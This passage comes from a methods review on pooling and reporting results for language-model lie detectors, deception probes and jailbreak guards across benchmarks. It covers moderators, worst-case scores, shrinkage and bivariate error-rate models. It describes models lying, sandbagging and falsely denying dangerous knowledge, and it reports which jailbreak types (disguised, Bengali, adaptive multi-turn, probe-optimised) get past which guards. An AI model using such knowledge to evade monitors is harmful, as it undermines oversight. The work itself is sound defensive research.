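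The confounding feature is easier to identify for the chain-of-thought judge, which has no separate chain of thought to read when the model is not a reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model, and the judge's balanced accuracy on it was 0.53, compared with 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, which has the same index of 14. Two Gemma 3 models also lack a separate chain of thought, and the judge scored 0.59 and 0.60 on them. It scored at least 0.74 on every other model with an index. The three models without a separate chain of thought are among the least capable in the set, so their low scores strengthen the correlation with capability, even though the missing chain of thought is the more obvious cause.

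Cochrane gives a medical example of the same mistake. Siblings tend to be close in age, so in studies of bone marrow transplants between them, success might appear to depend strongly on the donor's age when the cause is probably the patient's age.

### Lie types seen in training

Another possible moderator is whether the detector's training data included the type of lie in the test. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled replies in 12 settings. The lies included contradicting a fact the model had just stated correctly, agreeing with a user's mistake, and giving a false account of how the model chose an answer. They trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies using half the lie types, then tested them on the other half.

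AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without any training. Neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap. Because it uses the same detectors for both groups of lie types, this comparison is more trustworthy than one between different detectors on different benchmarks.

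A developer can usually find out whether a benchmark's lie types appeared in the detector's training data, so evaluators should always record this. If they pool benchmarks with familiar and unseen lie types, the average will depend mainly on how many familiar ones they included. The result for unseen types is more informative about performance in a deployment where new kinds of lie may appear.

It is harder to decide what counts as a type. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted a detector's success in a new setting better than their own categories did. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it could not draw pictures in text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, where a model again pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies told while playing a role. The 16 type-specific probes of Natarajan and colleagues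 also overlap. Their scores fall into four clusters, one of which contains evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. Separate rows for those six in a results table would add less information than they appear to.

Bad labels can also make one type of case look harder to classify than it is. Cooney and colleagues had a model check Harm Pressure Choice, a benchmark in which subject models give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. The checking model marked the answer key as wrong for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest replies. If the true label were the opposite one in all of these cases, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.77 (own calculation). The checking model also makes mistakes, so the real limit may be higher. Still, a low score on this benchmark may be due to bad labels, and readers could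 easily mistake it for evidence that this kind of lie is hard to detect.

### When an average hides a reversal

Comparing several possible moderators is easier when researchers test every combination of them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports AUROCs for every combination of six kinds of probe, two depths in one subject model and four sets of lies. The 48 AUROCs range from 0.12 to 0.84. Because the design is complete, the variance associated with probe type, depth and set of lies can be separated without overlap (own calculation).

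| Source of variation | Share of variance in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Set of lies | 74% |
| Kind of probe | 2% |
| Depth in the subject model | 2% |
| Combinations of the three | 22% |

The choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice of probe, at least for this subject model. Layer depth has almost no effect on average, but that average hides differences between sets of lies. Moving from the shallower to the deeper layer raised the average AUROC slightly on lies about a user's gender, from 0.43 to 0.48, and lowered it from 0.59 to 0.35 on Harm Pressure Choice.

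The average AUROC over all 48 results is 0.44, which makes the probes look as if they learned almost nothing, because it combines types of case with very different results. The average was 0.68 when subject models lied about their own identity and 0.17 when they falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. An AUROC of 0.17 is as far from chance as 0.83, so the probes picked up a signal in both cases, but in the second they tended to score lies lower than honest answers.

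Cochrane calls a reversal of this kind a qualitative interaction. It is rare in medicine, where a treatment that helps one group seldom harms another, and reviewers sometimes cite this as a reason to prioritize the overall average. That argument is much weaker for linear probes, because every probe EleutherAI tested reversed somewhere. A developer who saw only an average of 0.44 would discard such a probe as useless, but the separate results would show that it ranks one kind of lie as more honest than the truth.

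### Too many explanations for too few benchmarks

Separate results are attractive partly because analysts can always find a difference between benchmarks that might explain why results vary. However, Cochrane recommends meta-regression only when there are at least ten studies for each moderator in the model. Even ten may be too few if most share the same value of the moderator. Few detector evaluations include the twenty benchmarks needed for two moderators.

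Natarajan and colleagues sort their ten benchmarks into six types, such as role-play, pressure and sandbagging. Four types have two benchmarks each and two have only one. Randomly assigned groups of these sizes would, on average, account for five-ninths of the variance between the scores (own calculation). The R² formula for τ² corrects for this on average, but with so few benchmarks its estimates can be far off in either direction. A type with one benchmark has no estimate of its own spread, and its subgroup result is just that benchmark's score.

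With few benchmarks, a test can also miss a real moderator. Suppose ten benchmarks are split evenly between two types, and scores within each type vary as much as the baseline probe's scores did overall. The difference between the two averages would have to reach 0.24 in AUROC to be significant, or 0.30 if eight benchmarks were of one type and two of the other (own calculation). *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that subgroup tests are often underpowered and that a non-significant result does not rule out a true difference. An evaluator who finds no significant moderator therefore has little reason to conclude that the detector works equally well on every type.

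Searching for moderators after collecting the scores makes false positives more likely. A benchmark has dozens of features, including its length, topic, language, age, source and share of lies. An evaluator who tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, even if none is related to performance. Cochrane calls this data dredging, and notes that reviewers can usually find a false explanation for differences between studies if they try enough features.

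The advice to match probes to threats has had only a limited independent test. Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues, and its median balanced accuracy across the models they tested fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another. This is evidence against using the new instructions to build a better general probe, a use from which Natarajan and colleagues had found only a small gain. Cooney and colleagues did not test the main proposal, which is to match separate probes to separate kinds of lie.

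### Choosing moderators before the scores are in

The simplest safeguard is to name the moderators before running the detector. An evaluator might choose whether the lie was prompted or trained, and whether the detector's training data included that type of lie. The evaluator should also define each category in advance, so that nobody can reclassify a benchmark after seeing its result. Cochrane allows reviewers to examine other features afterwards if they label the analysis as post hoc. Readers can then treat a surprising pattern as a hypothesis to test on the next set of benchmarks.

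Naming moderators in advance prevents dredging, but it doesn't separate features that occur together. For that, evaluators need to build the missing combinations, as Cooney and colleagues did when they prompted a model to keep the gender secret. A factorial test suite does this systematically. With three features that each have two values, it would contain eight kinds of benchmark:

- The subject model lies because of a prompt, or because of training.
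- The lie is about the outside world, or about the model itself.
- The detector's training data included lies of this type, or did not.

Researchers can then test each feature by comparing four benchmarks with the other four, with the other two features balanced across the groups. They can also check whether one feature matters only in combination with another. For example, if the Did-You-Lie probe did badly only on trained lies about the model itself, its scores would be low on only two of the eight benchmarks. Two or more benchmarks of each kind would be better, because a single one might be unusual for reasons unrelated to the three features.

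Some evaluations already contain parts of such a design. Moustafa and colleagues tested each probe at each depth on each set of lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained some probes on lies that a model was told to tell and others on lies it told unprompted, then tested how well each group worked on the other kind of lie. EleutherAI's collection of 28 test sets includes several in which only the form of the deceptive claim changes.

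Comparisons within one suite are also the most useful for a later meta-analysis. If five laboratories each measured the drop in performance from prompted to trained lies, with the same detector and the same behaviour, a random-effects model could pool the five drops to estimate the effect of training, with most other differences between laboratories removed. Cochrane considers differences found within studies more reliable than differences between studies, and more convincing when several studies repeat them.

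### Using separate results

Separate results are worth publishing only if they could change someone's decision. EleutherAI's text-based detector had AUROCs of at least 0.956 on Iris and between 0.859 and 0.923 on Notus. A developer who needs an AUROC of at least 0.80 would accept it on either dataset, so separate results add little. The same developer would accept the baseline judge for cases like those in Iris but reject it for cases like those in Notus, and an overall figure would hide that difference.

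The developer also has to know which type of case the classifier will face. This is often possible for a narrow task. For example, a company that wants to catch a sales assistant exaggerating product claims can test on exaggeration. But a laboratory monitoring a new model for hidden goals can't specify the lies so precisely, because it doesn't know what the model might be hiding or how it would hide it.

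Natarajan and colleagues suggest running many specialised probes at once, but this is a partial solution because false alarms accumulate. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15% (own calculation). The true figure would be lower because many of the probes overlap, but the overlap also reduces how many additional lies the extra probes can catch. Without a reliable way to tell which probe to trust on a given reply, the laboratory would not get the accuracy that each probe achieves on the type of lie it specialises in.

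## The case for reporting the worst result

Separate results let the developer decide how much each type of case matters, but someone trying to misuse a model can choose which type to send. Suppose a guard blocks 99% of harmful requests in each of nine writing styles and 10% of those in a tenth. It blocks about 90% on average across the styles, but anyone who finds the tenth will get through nine times out of ten. On this view, developers should report the lowest score because the average doesn't show how easily someone can get through once they find the guard's weakness.

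This view is most common among security researchers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that testing defences on fixed sets of known jailbreaks makes them look stronger than they are, and describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defences against instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and reports the results of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each. Several defences that did well against fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive ones succeed. The two sets of results are not quite comparable, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 50% is about 35% to 65% (own calculation).

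### Worst-group accuracy

Machine learning has a similar measure called worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimise their error on the worst of several predefined groups. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points and average accuracy stayed high.

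A classifier's accuracy in its worst group can be far below its average accuracy. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a conventionally trained income classifier had an average accuracy of 55% and an accuracy of 8% in its worst group.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy shows how a model would perform if the test data were heavily skewed towards the hardest group. Someone trying to misuse a model creates that skew on purpose. The paper also shows that the worst group in a test may not be the worst possible. One method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than its rivals on a set of bird images, but its performance fell by about 35% when the mix of species within the minority group changed.

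### Thirteen guards against nine attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine jailbreak guards, four of them in two versions (13 in total), using six sets of prompts.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 1,000 | jailbreaks written by hand |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | harmful requests that served as the starting point for six attacks: two optimised, two generated by a language model, one disguised and one multi-turn |
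| MultiJail | 315 | harmful requests in Bengali |
| SafeMTData | 600 | multi-turn attacks |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | ordinary harmless requests |
| OR-Bench | 1,000 | harmless requests that look harmful |

Wang and colleagues measured security in two ways. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guard fails to flag. The attack success rate is the share that get past both the guard and the subject model's own refusals and produce a reply that a judge model gives the highest harm score. They also measured false positives, delay and memory use.

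Which guard is best depends heavily on the type of attack. These are the pass rates for four guards protecting Llama 3 8B (lower is better). The columns for optimised and generated attacks each average two attacks (own calculation).

| Guard | Manual | Optimised | Generated | Disguised | Bengali | Multi-turn, fixed | Multi-turn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
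| GuardReasoner (reads prompts) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| WildGuard (reads prompts) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| GradientCuff | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

On manual jailbreaks, Prompt Guard performs best, followed by GuardReasoner, WildGuard and GradientCuff. On disguised and Bengali prompts, GradientCuff performs best and Prompt Guard worst. A company that tested only on manual jailbreaks would choose Prompt Guard, which missed every Bengali prompt.

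A guard's failures do not always become failures of the whole system. Prompt Guard let all 315 Bengali prompts through, but only 4.4% of them succeeded against Llama 3, compared with 25.4% against Vicuna 13B, a subject model that refuses less. A developer who reports a worst case therefore has to specify whether it describes the guard alone or the guard together with a particular subject model.

For the whole system, average and worst-case attack success rates give very different rankings.

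| Guard | Llama 3, average | Llama 3, worst | Vicuna, average | Vicuna, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (reads prompts) | 0.135 | 0.920 | 0.156 | 0.940 |
| GuardReasoner (reads replies) | 0.141 | 0.950 | 0.192 | 0.900 |
| WildGuard (reads prompts) | 0.143 | 0.960 | 0.185 | 0.920 |
| GradientCuff | 0.148 | 0.640 | 0.411 | 0.930 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.163 | 0.910 | 0.343 | 0.980 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.303 | 0.893 | 0.537 | 0.980 |

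Every developer should know a guard's worst results, because an average can hide them. GuardReasoner has the best average of the 13 guards, 0.135, but one attack succeeded against it 92% of the time. The adaptive multi-turn attack beat almost every guard, so few of them offer much protection against someone who can use it.

Ranking guards by their worst result works badly here. SmoothLLM comes last of the 13 guards on average but second on worst result. Llama 3 with no guard had a worst result of 0.910, which would tie for third and beat nine of the guards. Most of these differences are probably noise, because the adaptive multi-turn attack started from only 100 requests, so a success rate near 0.92 has a standard error of almost 0.03.

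Changing the subject model is a good test of whether a ranking is stable. The guards rank similarly on Llama 3 and Vicuna by average success rate (rank correlation 0.88, where 1 means identical orders), but their rankings by worst result are almost unrelated (−0.07; own calculations). GradientCuff's lead on Llama 3 is too large to be noise, but it disappears on Vicuna. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GradientCuff's reliance on the subject model's internal computations, which are less useful in a model with weaker safety training.

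Worst-case reporting also needs a measure of false alarms, since a guard that blocks everything would have a perfect worst case. GradientCuff wrongly flagged 8.3% of the ordinary AlpacaEval requests, more than any other guard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports both the share of attacks that bypass each guard and the share of safe instructions it blocks.

### Why more testing lowers the minimum

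The lowest of several scores tends to fall as the number of scores grows. The table gives the median lowest score for a hypothetical detector with a median true AUROC of 0.90, so half of all evaluations would find a lower minimum. The two columns in which true scores vary assume a τ of 0.3 on the logit scale (own calculations, assuming normal distributions on that scale).

| Number of benchmarks | Same true score everywhere, 50 examples per class | True scores vary, unlimited examples | True scores vary, 50 examples per class |
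|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The decline in the middle column is real, because a larger suite is more likely to include a hard benchmark, which developers should want to find. In the first data column, the detector's true score is 0.90 on every benchmark, so the decline is entirely sampling error. A developer who ran 20 small tests on that detector would still typically report a worst case of 0.82.

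Both effects penalise thorough testing. In the last column, for the same detector, a developer who stops after five benchmarks reports 0.84 and one who runs 20 reports 0.79. Requiring everyone to use the same suite would remove the incentive to stop early, but the smallest benchmarks would still be the most likely to produce a low score by chance.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same problem in measures of fairness, such as the gap between a model's best and worst groups. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure they tested exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became more numerous and therefore smaller.

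Resampling the data, a common way to calculate an interval, made the problem worse. In 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true accuracy, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero. Lum and colleagues corrected the estimate by subtracting the average sampling variance, a method they trace to the same literature as τ². The intervals needed a second correction for the noise that resampling adds.

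A low score can also mislead for reasons other than sampling error. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), which covers patient subgroups, points out that the worst case is hard to define when the best achievable score differs between groups. Among lie-detection benchmarks, Harm Pressure Choice is a likely example, because its apparent label errors could limit even a perfect detector to 0.77. Reporting the worst result might then blame the detector for errors in the benchmark's labels.

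### Shrinking the scores

Statisticians can correct a noisy score by moving it towards the pooled mean. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, describe this as a weighted average of a study's own result and the average across all studies:

ỹᵢ = μ̂ + Bᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂), where Bᵢ = τ²/(τ² + vᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the observed score, vᵢ its sampling variance and μ̂ the pooled mean. Bᵢ is close to 1 for a large benchmark, so the estimate stays close to the observed score. Bᵢ is close to 0 when sampling error is much larger than the real differences between benchmarks.

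The detector in the last column of the table has a lowest score of 0.82 over ten benchmarks. With 50 examples per class, τ² is 0.09 and vᵢ is about 0.127, so Bᵢ is 0.41 and the best estimate for the lowest-scoring benchmark rises to 0.87. With 500 examples per class, Bᵢ would be 0.88 and the estimate would rise only to 0.83 (own calculations).

The estimate of 0.87 applies to the benchmark with the lowest observed score. It is too high as an estimate of the lowest true score among the ten, which is typically 0.85, because the hardest benchmark may be a different one whose observed score was higher by chance. Replacing Bᵢ with its square root corrects for this and moves the lowest score in the example from 0.82 to 0.85. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses*, a methods paper for a survey of many countries, uses the square-root version to estimate how many countries have effects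 beyond a threshold.

Shrinkage barely changes the results for the baseline judge in the lie-detection competition. Its lowest AUROC, 0.526 on Notus, rises only to 0.529 with the full correction, so chance does not explain the judge's poor results there.

The correction can also hide a real failure. It assumes that, before seeing the scores, nobody has reason to expect one benchmark to be harder than another, a condition that Higgins and colleagues call exchangeability. An evaluator who knows that a guard was trained only on English has reason to expect a lower score on a Bengali benchmark. Pulling that low score towards the average of the English ones would make the guard look safer than it is, especially if the Bengali test were small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes an alternative that models performance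 using the attributes that define each group and can produce reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

### The chance of falling below a floor

Some measures fall between the average and the minimum. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) measures a model by its lowest average performance on any subpopulation of at least a chosen size. The equivalent for benchmarks is to average the lowest third or half of the scores. The judge's lowest AUROC is 0.526, the mean of its lowest three is 0.556 and the mean of all six is 0.758. An average of several low scores is less sensitive than the minimum to one score that is low by chance, but the evaluator has to choose how many to include.

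A developer with a minimum required AUROC can instead use the predictive distribution to estimate the probability that the AUROC on a new benchmark will fall below it. On the logit scale, the judge's distribution has a centre of 1.70 and a scale parameter of 1.36. An AUROC of 0.70 has a logit of 0.85, which is (1.70 − 0.85)/1.36 = 0.63 units below the centre. With four degrees of freedom, the t distribution gives a 28% probability of an AUROC below 0.70 (own calculation).

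Unlike the minimum, this probability does not automatically get worse as the number of benchmarks grows. It can also be fairly stable under different assumptions. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 psychological studies and estimated a 5% chance that a new study's true effect would have the opposite sign to the average. Under three other sets of assumptions, the estimate stayed between about 3% and 5%.

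The judge's 28% estimate is much less reliable. Three of its six observed scores are below 0.70, which suggests a probability of 50%. Counting adjusted scores, as in the country survey, also gives 50%, because all three remain below 0.70 after shrinkage.

The mismatch arises because the model fits a single bell curve to the judge's two clusters of scores.

| Range of AUROC | Observed results | Predicted share |
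|---|---|---|
| 0.611 or lower | 3 of 6 | 21% |
| Between 0.611 and 0.949 | 0 of 6 | 58% |
| 0.949 or higher | 3 of 6 | 21% |

Much of the middle range is above 0.70, so the model counts many scores as acceptable even though the judge has never produced any like them (own calculations). Using REML's larger τ² raises the estimate to about 33%, but the curve still has only one peak.

The 50% figure isn't necessarily correct either, because the six results come from only two datasets, and the judge did badly on one of them, Notus. If future benchmarks resemble either Iris or Notus, the probability of a score below 0.70 is roughly the share that resemble Notus. One failure in two datasets is compatible with any share from 1% to 99% (own calculation, exact 95% interval). Higgins and colleagues mention mixture distributions, which allow for several unknown groups of studies, but a mixture model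 would still be fitted to the same two datasets. A developer should therefore report that the judge failed on one of two datasets, and treat 28% as the output of a model that fits these data poorly.

When scores don't form clusters, the probability is more useful if the developer sets the floor before seeing the results. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even with prediction intervals that have the right coverage on average. The same caution applies to this probability because it comes from the same distribution.

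### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The probability of falling below a floor applies to one new benchmark that nobody chose for its difficulty. A misuser can try several kinds of prompt. If each kind had an independent 28% chance of pushing the detector below its floor, a misuser who tried five would have an 81% chance of finding at least one that did (own calculation). Once the misuser knows which kind works, the 28% no longer applies to their next attempt.

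Even this calculation holds only if the misuser picks from a fixed list. An adversary who can see whether each attempt succeeds may be able to design inputs to defeat one particular detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. The probe blocked none of the prompts that an attack had optimised against it, because the attack moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. An average or prediction interval calculated from ordinary harmful prompts could not have shown this, because those prompts were not optimised against the probe.

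The lowest published score doesn't guarantee performance against such an adversary either. In the same study, a guard model reduced the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. A second attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who had run only the first attack would have reported 3% as the worst case. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the combination of safeguards, adversary and subject model. Evaluators should therefore report a worst-case figure together with the attacks they tried, the search budget and the subject model.

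The strength of this objection depends on what the adversary can do. It is strongest for a public chatbot, where people can make many attempts and share what works. It is weaker if the developer suspends accounts after a few blocked requests, because a misuser then has less chance to search for inputs that the classifier misses. When a lie detector checks ordinary replies, there may be no one searching for its weaknesses, and the estimated probability can then be meaningful. That would change if developers trained the subject model to produce replies that the detector accepts, because the training would amount to a search for those weaknesses.

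## Whether to pool ranking ability or error rates at a fixed threshold

Means, random-effects estimates, subgroup results and worst cases can all summarise either AUROCs or error rates. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, but a filter in use has a single threshold. Its users notice the true positive rate and the false positive rate at that threshold, and both can change a great deal between benchmarks while AUROC stays the same.

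### When the scores shift but the ranking does not

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for safe requests, a mean of 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. Its AUROC is 0.92. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of safe requests and 37% of harmful ones (own calculations). Two other benchmarks are worded differently, and every score, safe or harmful, is half a standard deviation lower on one and half a standard deviation higher on the other.

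| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Up by 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |

The detector separates the two classes equally well in every row, but its false positive rate is 14 times as high in the last row as in the first.

AUROC is also a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold even when nothing shifts. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector with the same AUROC of 0.92 catches 66% of harmful requests if their scores are twice as spread out as those of safe requests, but 7% if they are half as spread out (own calculations).

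### Threshold problems in published results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the Apollo deception probe in 2025, reporting a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the probe's scores over each reply, then sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all those replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the threshold set as described, the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The drop means that the corrected threshold is higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. An AUROC would not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't depend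 on the choice of threshold.

Two detectors can also have the same AUROC and behave very differently at their thresholds. On trained lies, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes had the same median AUROC, 0.75, but balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues set both thresholds the same way, to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the true positive rate is only four percentage points above the false positive rate. At 0.65, the gap is 30 points.

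The strict target of 1% false positives could explain most of the Apollo probe's near-chance result, even if the scores did not shift and the threshold still fitted the data. If honest and deceptive scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only 8.5% of lies at a false positive rate of exactly 1%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best possible threshold would raise that to 0.68 (own calculations).

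*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides a clearer example of a shift. Hu converted seven safety datasets, each with about 100 harmful and 100 benign items, into one task in which language models chose option A to flag an item or option B to leave it alone. Hu then swapped the letters. Before the swap, the open model OLMo-2-7B flagged 3% of the benign items and missed 80% of the immoral ones on Ethics, a set of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. After the swap, it flagged 73% and missed 2%. If the scores for both classes follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the classes only grew from 1.0 to 1.4 standard deviations, while the effective threshold moved by 2.5 (own calculation). Rewording the instructions usually mattered less. Across four models and three datasets, it left the main type of error unchanged in 11 of 12 cases.

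Better-calibrated confidence would not fix this. The general-purpose models in Hu's study averaged about 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant, reduced the error in stated confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it left every decision unchanged, because it moves scores towards 50% without moving any across it. A detector's probabilities can therefore be well calibrated on average while its false positive rate is still wrong for a particular use.

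### Pooling the two rates together

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. They report sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The older way to pool these results used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds among healthy people. Reitsma, Glas and colleagues (2005), in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*, point out that this removes the effect of differing thresholds but loses information about how the test performs. The same odds ratio can describe a test that misses many sick people or one that wrongly flags many healthy people. They recommend a bivariate model, which keeps sensitivity and specificity separate but analyses them together.

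Derezea, Ades and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Support Document 25*, describe a version that works directly with counts, as part of their guidance for NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which tests and treatments to fund. Applied to detectors, it has two levels:

1. On benchmark i, the number of positives that the detector flags follows a binomial distribution with n₊ examples and a true rate TPRᵢ. The number of negatives that it flags follows another, with n₋ examples and a true rate FPRᵢ. This level accounts for sampling error.
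2. The pair (logit TPRᵢ, logit FPRᵢ) comes from a two-dimensional normal distribution. It has two means, two between-benchmark variances and a correlation, ρ, between the rates.

Working with counts avoids the problem that perfect scores have no finite value on the logit scale. Such scores are common here. For example, five of Hu's six general-purpose models missed none of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The tutorial *Metadta* recommends models of this type because the usual normal approximation is poor when rates are close to 0 or 1, or when there are few studies.

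The correlation helps explain why benchmarks differ. If scores shift between benchmarks, the two rates rise and fall together and ρ is positive. If some benchmarks are harder, the detector catches fewer positives on them and flags more negatives, so ρ is negative. Medical papers usually report the correlation between sensitivity and specificity, which has the opposite sign. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation of Periapical Lesions on Cone-Beam Computed Tomography* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that look for infections around the roots of teeth, reports a correlation of +0.62. Studies with higher sensitivity tended to have higher specificity, so differing thresholds were not the main reason for the variation.

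Researchers plot the results with true positive rate against false positive rate. The summary point marks the average of each rate, and a confidence region around it shows how uncertain those averages are. A larger prediction region shows where the pair of rates for a new study should fall. The summary ROC curve shows the expected true positive rate at each false positive rate.

The summary point makes sense only if every study used the same threshold, and requiring this can exclude many studies. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* included 30 studies of a questionnaire called the MDQ, but only 19 had used the recommended cut-off of 7. Those 19 gave an average sensitivity of 0.65 and an average specificity of 0.79. Evaluators of detectors can avoid this problem by running the same detector at the same threshold on every benchmark. If they instead tune the threshold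 separately on each benchmark, the results no longer share a threshold, and the detector looks better than it would in use.

### An example with seven benchmarks

Hu publishes both error rates for each general-purpose model on each dataset, so readers can try the bivariate approach. These are OLMo's results.

| Benchmark | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 1% | 28% |
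| ToxiChat | 2% | 34% |
| Ethics | 3% | 21% |
| WildGuard | 6% | 69% |
| BeaverTails | 7% | 6% |
| XSTest | 9% | 84% |
| Aegis | 41% | 79% |

A simple version of the fit weights the benchmarks equally, adds half an example to each count, assumes 100 examples per class, and subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the logits. This gives a summary point with a false positive rate of 6% and a true positive rate of 43%. On the logit scale, τ is 1.13 for the false positive rate and 1.54 for the true positive rate, and their correlation is 0.59. One version of the summary ROC curve regresses the true positive logit on the false positive logit. It gives expected true positive rates of 23%, 43% and 69% at false positive rates of 2%, 6% and 20% (own calculations, like the other figures for OLMo below).

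The positive correlation suggests that shifts account for part of the variation. Squaring it shows that about a third of the variance in the true positive rate is associated with the false positive rate. The rest probably reflects real differences in how well OLMo recognises each kind of harm. The clearest case is BeaverTails, where OLMo flagged harmful and benign items about equally often. A detector that could tell them apart would have flagged harmful items more often at any threshold.

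Seven benchmarks are too few to estimate the correlation between the observed logits precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with no threshold effect. OLMo's separate 95% prediction intervals for a new benchmark run from 0.3% to 61% for the false positive rate and from 1% to 98% for the true positive rate, so its average rates are almost useless for predicting its performance on another dataset. The correlation can also depend heavily on one benchmark. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, it is 0.19 with all seven benchmarks and −0.58 without XSTest.

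### Why separate I² values mislead

Pooling each rate separately, with its own I², instead of using the bivariate model can make a detector's ability seem to vary when it doesn't. The invented detector in the first table recognises harm equally well on all three benchmarks. With 1,000 examples per class on each benchmark, I² would still be 99% for the true positive rate and 92% for the false positive rate (own calculations), and a reader would probably conclude that the detector recognises harm much better on some benchmarks than on others.

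Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues (2016) argue in *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies* that reviewers should at least question using I² and Cochran's Q on sensitivity and specificity, because neither statistic can separate threshold effects from other variation. The bivariate model can separate them because it gives the variance in one rate at a fixed value of the other. For OLMo, fixing the false positive rate reduces the variance in the logit of the true positive rate from 2.4 to 1.6.

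The same objection does not apply to I² for AUROC, since a shift leaves AUROC unchanged. Random-effects pooling of logit AUROCs is therefore still a valid summary of ranking ability, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful requests a filter will catch.

Medical reviewers have been slow to adopt the better methods. Of the 53 meta-analyses that Naaktgeboren and colleagues examined, 31 used I² and only three gave a prediction interval or region. *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* (2024) found that 185 of 242 meta-analyses used I², including 122 that had fitted a bivariate model, for which I² is inappropriate.

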